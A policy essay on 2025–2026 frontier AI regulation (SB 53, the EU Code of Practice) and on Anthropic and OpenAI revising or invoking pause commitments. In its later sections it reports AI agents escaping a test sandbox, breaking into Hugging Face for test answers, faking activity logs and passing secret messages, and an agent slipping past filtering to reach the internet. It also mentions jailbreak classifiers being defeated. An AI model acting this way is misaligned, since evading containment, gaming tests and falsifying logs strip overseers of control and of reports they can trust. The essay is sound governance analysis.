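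SB 53's new whistleblower protections are also limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if no law has been broken. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong, because other employees keep their existing right under California labour law to report violations. But an engineer outside the safety team who sees something dangerous and legal gets little from SB 53.

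### The European Code of Practice

The European Union worked in the opposite order, starting with binding duties. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how a company can show it meets these duties. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duties.

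Independent experts drafted the Code. Bengio, who had called for regulation at Seoul, helped lead the work on its Safety and Security chapter.

Under that chapter, a company writes a framework and sets measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. It must explain why the risk is acceptable at those tiers, leave a safety margin, and continue developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. This only partly addresses Campos's complaint about risk tolerance, because the company still proposes the criteria and may define them by what a model can do without giving a probability of disaster.

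Whenever the company updates the framework, it must record how and why in a changelog. It must also send the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for the largest companies is far more than California's $1 million per violation.

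### Loosening a safeguard under each set of rules

Suppose a company's framework says it can release a new model only after outside experts have tried and failed to get serious help from it with a biological weapon. The release date is close, the experts have not finished, and the company would like its own staff to do the testing instead.

Under a purely voluntary framework, the company can edit the sentence and then release the model the same day. If it signed the Seoul commitments, it has promised to explain the change, but nobody can force it to. It could also leave the sentence in place and ignore it, risking embarrassment and perhaps a claim under ordinary consumer law that it had misled the public.

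California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its published safety framework, but the company can still delete a commitment to outside evaluation from it. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The company has 30 days after the change to publish the revised framework and its justification, which seems to allow it to release a model first and explain afterwards. However, its report on the model, due by the day of release, would have to say how far outside evaluators had been involved. The framework must also describe the company's approach to using outside evaluators, but a company could meet that requirement by saying it will use them when it judges it useful.

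A signatory to the Code would find this edit much harder to make. The Code calls for independent outside evaluation. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that have searched properly and found nobody qualified, but not for tight schedules. The company could leave the Code, but it would then have to convince the Commission in some other way that it was meeting its duties under the AI Act, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

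Under California's law, a company can still raise a capability threshold, drop a pause commitment or add a competitor clause if it publishes the change and gives a reason. An unannounced material change, like the one xAI made in 2025, is no longer lawful. Zhu proposed that companies also itemize what they weakened, but the law does not require this. In the European Union, a company can also rewrite its own risk tiers, but it no longer makes the final decision on whether they are adequate.

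### Who wanted the laws, and why

Anthropic had presented its RSP as a possible model for regulation, and in July 2025 it proposed a law quite close to what SB 53 became. The proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, would have required the largest developers to publish frameworks and test summaries and forbidden them to lie about compliance. Anthropic wanted a law partly because companies could otherwise withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models grew more powerful. It endorsed SB 53 that September, saying it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. It also warned that without the bill, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

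That worry is sensible, but Anthropic's proposal mainly addresses the part about disclosure. It would still have allowed Anthropic to narrow its ASL-3 security standard, as the company had done two months earlier, provided it published the change.

OpenAI preferred federal rules. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to treat companies that had signed the European Code, or agreed to federal testing, as complying with California's requirements. It supported SB 53 only after he had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the AI Act required. Google signed the Code but warned that it could slow the development of AI in Europe.

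Some critics of state AI laws support federal regulation. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local in 2026 that he did not regret his opposition and wanted a federal institute to regulate how companies train models. But Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the choice was often between a state law and no law.

Most of the steps toward mandated disclosure came before companies weakened their frameworks in 2025, so those revisions are unlikely to have driven the turn as a whole. The AI Act was already law in August 2024, with a timetable for the Code, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 the same month. Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic made that year's revisions. The duty to publish frameworks entered the bill only in July, after those revisions but also just after the state's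 expert report, which the legislature's own analysis names as the source of the duty.

The legislature also explained its reasoning in the law. It found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It was criticizing companies that published too little, and its findings do not mention companies that had weakened their commitments. Anthropic's statements come closest to linking weakened commitments to the need for a law, but they describe backsliding only as a possibility. The weakenings probably made a law easier to argue for, but the turn to mandated disclosure had begun before them.

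### The laws in 2026

The first allegation of a breach came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the allegation came from the Midas Project, which had graded the Seoul signatories a year earlier. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at the "High" level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

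OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the safeguards applied only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and this one did not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the report it published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

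OpenAI could have amended the sentence before the release and given its reasons, which is about all that SB 53 requires. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" for that reason. The charge remains an allegation. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

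In July a much more serious incident exposed the limits of the reporting rule. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally, with some safeguards switched off, when agents running on the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the incident against the law's four categories of reportable incident. Three did not apply because nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited. On the fourth, they thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and doubted above all that the attack showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".

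A state official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive than it was in July, but they don't settle the question of catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena's more basic criticism still holds. The law requires a report only if an incident was deceptive or dangerous, but officials need a report to find that out.

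Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's text partly supports him. Under the bill, an incident was reportable if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Nobody would have had to show deception, though whether the attack had increased that risk would still have been open to dispute.

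OpenAI disclosed the attack itself, and on 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, before anyone outside can use them. The Next Web called OpenAI the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. The request is a real change of position, whatever the motive, because OpenAI had fought SB 1047. Calvin welcomed it but found OpenAI's account of its earlier support for SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before.

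California also took OpenAI to court. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported on 16 November that Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit accused the company of inadequate safeguards and of obstructing his investigation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and broke its own internal policies.

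These accusations resemble what SB 53 forbids, but the statutes on the complaint's title page are the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair-competition law also covers business practices that other laws prohibit, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case. Nobody has yet proved the allegations. State officials interpret SB 53 as not having required OpenAI to report the attack. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

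New York and Illinois have followed California with laws that OpenAI backed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 includes something close to the audits that California dropped. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might go unreported in those states too.

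## Anthropic drops its pause commitment, and early supporters look back

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), removing the promise to pause that had been the policy's best-known feature since 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted RSPs in 2023, led the rewrite. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and started arguing for the change a month later.

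### What version 3.0 changed

Until then, Anthropic had promised to pause if it did not have the required safeguards ready in time, subject to the competitor clause it had adopted in October 2024. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones and will add stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It can also now be the first to cross a threshold, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old clause applied only when a rival had crossed it or was about to.

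Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but gave up its promises about future models. It still promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. But security good enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, for example, is now one of several "industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic says it will promote but does not promise to follow alone.

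In exchange, Anthropic added two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why the company decided to go ahead with them. If that decision rests partly on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable" rather than hard commitments. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two fairly modest goals, launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report.

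Anthropic has to bring in an outside reviewer only if a model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted the Risk Report. Williams and Freund objected that it is otherwise "grading its own homework". Version 3.2, at the end of April, partly addressed their objection by letting the trust request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewer. Version 3.1 had already added that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which Anthropic acknowledged had also been true under version 3.0. Neither of these updates nor version 3.3, in May, restored the commitment to pause.

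### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky gave his own reasons in a post published the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). By his account, RSPs were meant to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about which risks were real. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause, without regulation behind it, was never a core goal.

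Karnofsky thinks RSPs pushed Anthropic hardest where the target was difficult but reachable. Under ASL-3, its models had to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, from people seeking help with certain weapons. Anthropic had to build classifiers, separate filters that screen requests and answers. It then needed busy teams across the company to run them cheaply, and it had to deal with customers who wanted exemptions and make sure partners offering its models used the classifiers too. Karnofsky believes none of this would have happened without something like the RSP, though he is unsure it was worth the effort.

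Replying to the post, Oliver Habryka doubted that the filters were much of an obstacle and guessed that about ten hours' work would defeat them. Others pointed out that his example concerned a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 filters did not cover at the time. One of the researchers behind that example then said that their team had also got past the biological filters, with about 40 hours of work, and had reported the flaw and seen it fixed. So the filters made misuse harder, but a skilled team could still get past them.

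The safeguards for more capable models were harder to build. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed hackers by then unless the company paused, possibly for years, or slowed down almost as much. This distorted the company's assessment of risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to provide safeguards it could not build, so its staff had a strong reason to conclude that the model had not. Karnofsky does not think they made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure.

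Anthropic's record shows how much room there was for such pressure. On 10 February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of its thresholds, but that this was becoming hard to rule out and the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold, the hardest for Anthropic to rule out, and kept only a higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year. The timing does not prove that Anthropic was avoiding an awkward result, since the rewrite had been under way for a year and crossing the old threshold would have required a written safety argument, not an automatic pause.

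One commenter told Karnofsky that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate its risks, people should doubt the company's ability to govern itself. He answered that the pressure was psychological, not imposed by executives, and that feeling it did not show a failure of governance. He is probably right that staff will report risks more honestly when an unwelcome finding no longer stops the company's work. The drawback is that Anthropic no longer has to stop anything when it finds that risk is high.

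Karnofsky also expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone", unable to show that their models are safe but also unable to convince anyone else that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The old RSP would have required a pause at the start of this period, when the company had the least evidence to show the public. Anthropic had faced a smaller version of the problem in 2024, when it admitted that its methods could not reliably establish the sixfold safety margin it had aimed for in version 1.0.

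He concludes from this that a company that paused alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" while its rivals treated the pause as an opportunity. He objects to promising a unilateral pause in advance, when nobody can specify well which circumstances would justify it, but he does not rule out pausing if the circumstances are right.

The argument is weakest where it treats the lack of political will as a fact about the world that Anthropic can only adapt to. A commenter replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could help create that will by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Williams and Freund made a milder version of the same point, arguing that if no company can slow down alone, then by Anthropic's own logic it should be pushing harder for regulation. Karnofsky himself agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and another reader wished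 he had put that sentence earlier in the post.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky's account of his aims is fairly well supported. In 2023 he had presented agreement on conditional pauses as a route to regulation, and even Habryka wrote that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent with him. But METR had defined an RSP partly by the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep scaling, and Anthropic had written in version 1.0 that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Someone reading that commitment would not have guessed that pausing was a minor part of the plan. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

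Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company's hands. In a 2023 exchange that he quoted as evidence, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether they would, and by April 2026, according to Mowshowitz, it stood at about 0%.

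In the discussion of version 3.0, Hubinger replied to Habryka that he had been explaining the policy's terms, not predicting whether Anthropic would change them. Habryka asked him to imagine LessWrong promising never to share users' private messages, then rewriting its privacy policy and sharing them. Hubinger is right that version 1.0 set out conditions, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and the conditions couldn't establish that because the company could delete them.

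Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought the Hubinger quotation was a poor example but conceded that staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism. He also said that employees had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025. Anthropic therefore kept the pause commitment in its public policy for about a year, through the May 2025 revision, while the person it had hired to work on that policy was arguing for removing the commitment.

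Hubinger's view of RSPs had changed too. In 2023, his case for them in *RSPs are pauses done right* had openly depended on governments making them mandatory. He now wrote that this was "extremely unlikely", that people should therefore put less weight on the original plan, and that version 3.0 relied on transparency instead. The change was in his forecast of what governments would do. Another participant went further and told Habryka that his view of RSPs had aged better than their own.

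Habryka called Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and said the company was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it to account for breaking a promise. He had told its staff for years that they could not make model weights safe from state hackers, and Karnofsky now largely agreed. Habryka concluded that people working on AI safety should give up on conditional commitments and press for laws that slow AI directly, such as liability for harm or limits on new data centres. Karnofsky thought the lack of political will was an even stronger reason not to campaign for an immediate pause. The laws passed by then did not show who was right, since they mostly required disclosure and neither man had got the kind he wanted.

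Mowshowitz thought the main damage was to trust. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it. But he thought people had relied on the promise, and he saw a pattern, because Anthropic had earlier let people believe it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities and had then done so. He argued that outsiders should now treat anything in the policy as a statement of intent. Karnofsky had complained that the outcry over any loosening made the old policy too hard to revise. Mowshowitz had a good answer, which was that the prospect of that outcry was the only thing enforcing the policy. He promised that if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause, he would say publicly that he had been wrong.

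Williams and Freund, by contrast, disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they compared the alternatives. Their main objection was that losing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and then used its escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that the risk it was adding was small. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more about its decisions, and they had never thought a pause likely. They still worried that other companies would copy the retreat without publishing Risk Reports.

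This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it does less to show that the new policy is safer. Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports but told *Time* that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect. Without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

### Weaker pledges at four companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers called this moving the goalposts, and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change it made in version 3.0.

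Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to be cautious about the grades, because they are matters of judgement. It matters less for the finding about pause promises, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

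The finding groups together rather different changes. Anthropic removed its commitment entirely, whereas OpenAI had added a competitor clause but kept its rule about halting development at the "Critical" level. The change seems to have had little effect on Anthropic's grades. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, its overall grade is a C+, the same as the previous winter, and it still has the highest mark for safety frameworks, a B-. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said that companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. Karnofsky had denied this about Anthropic in February, saying that version 3.0 gave the company flexibility and did not commit it to going ahead whatever the risk.

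### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In the same post, Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like an RSP. OpenAI announced a pause within six months of the post.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI said it had used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's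 *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

The technology site tbreak reported that, besides the break-in, OpenAI's reasons for stopping included preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the level at which it must halt development. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra had reached that level, so it seems to have stopped before the framework clearly required it to. Even so, the threshold was part of its public explanation, which is roughly how supporters of RSPs had hoped thresholds would work.

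The second pause began with a fault in OpenAI's containment. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to limit it to a stored copy of the web, and it reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and later stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In the statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said that its safety case, the argument that the work was safe enough to do, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company did not mention a capability threshold.

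Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of this pause as 11 days, up to 1 October, apparently counting from the incident itself. Condon's Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, which would make the wider pause about six days long.

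Karnofsky's prediction still holds, but only narrowly. Both pauses followed a security failure, and OpenAI's framework did not clearly require either. They were also short, apart from the hold on the largest run, because OpenAI had specific weaknesses to fix and could resume once it was satisfied. The pause he thought would be too damaging for Anthropic might have lasted years, with no obvious end point. Still, a leading company stopped some of its most important work while its rivals carried on, and it told Condon that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

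Events gave less support to his fear that a company pausing alone would look alarmist. By late September, lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the companies to slow down, and the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. The escaped agents had given the public a visible example of a company losing control of its models, which Anthropic's weapons research had not. His pessimism about government action was better founded. That week, President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
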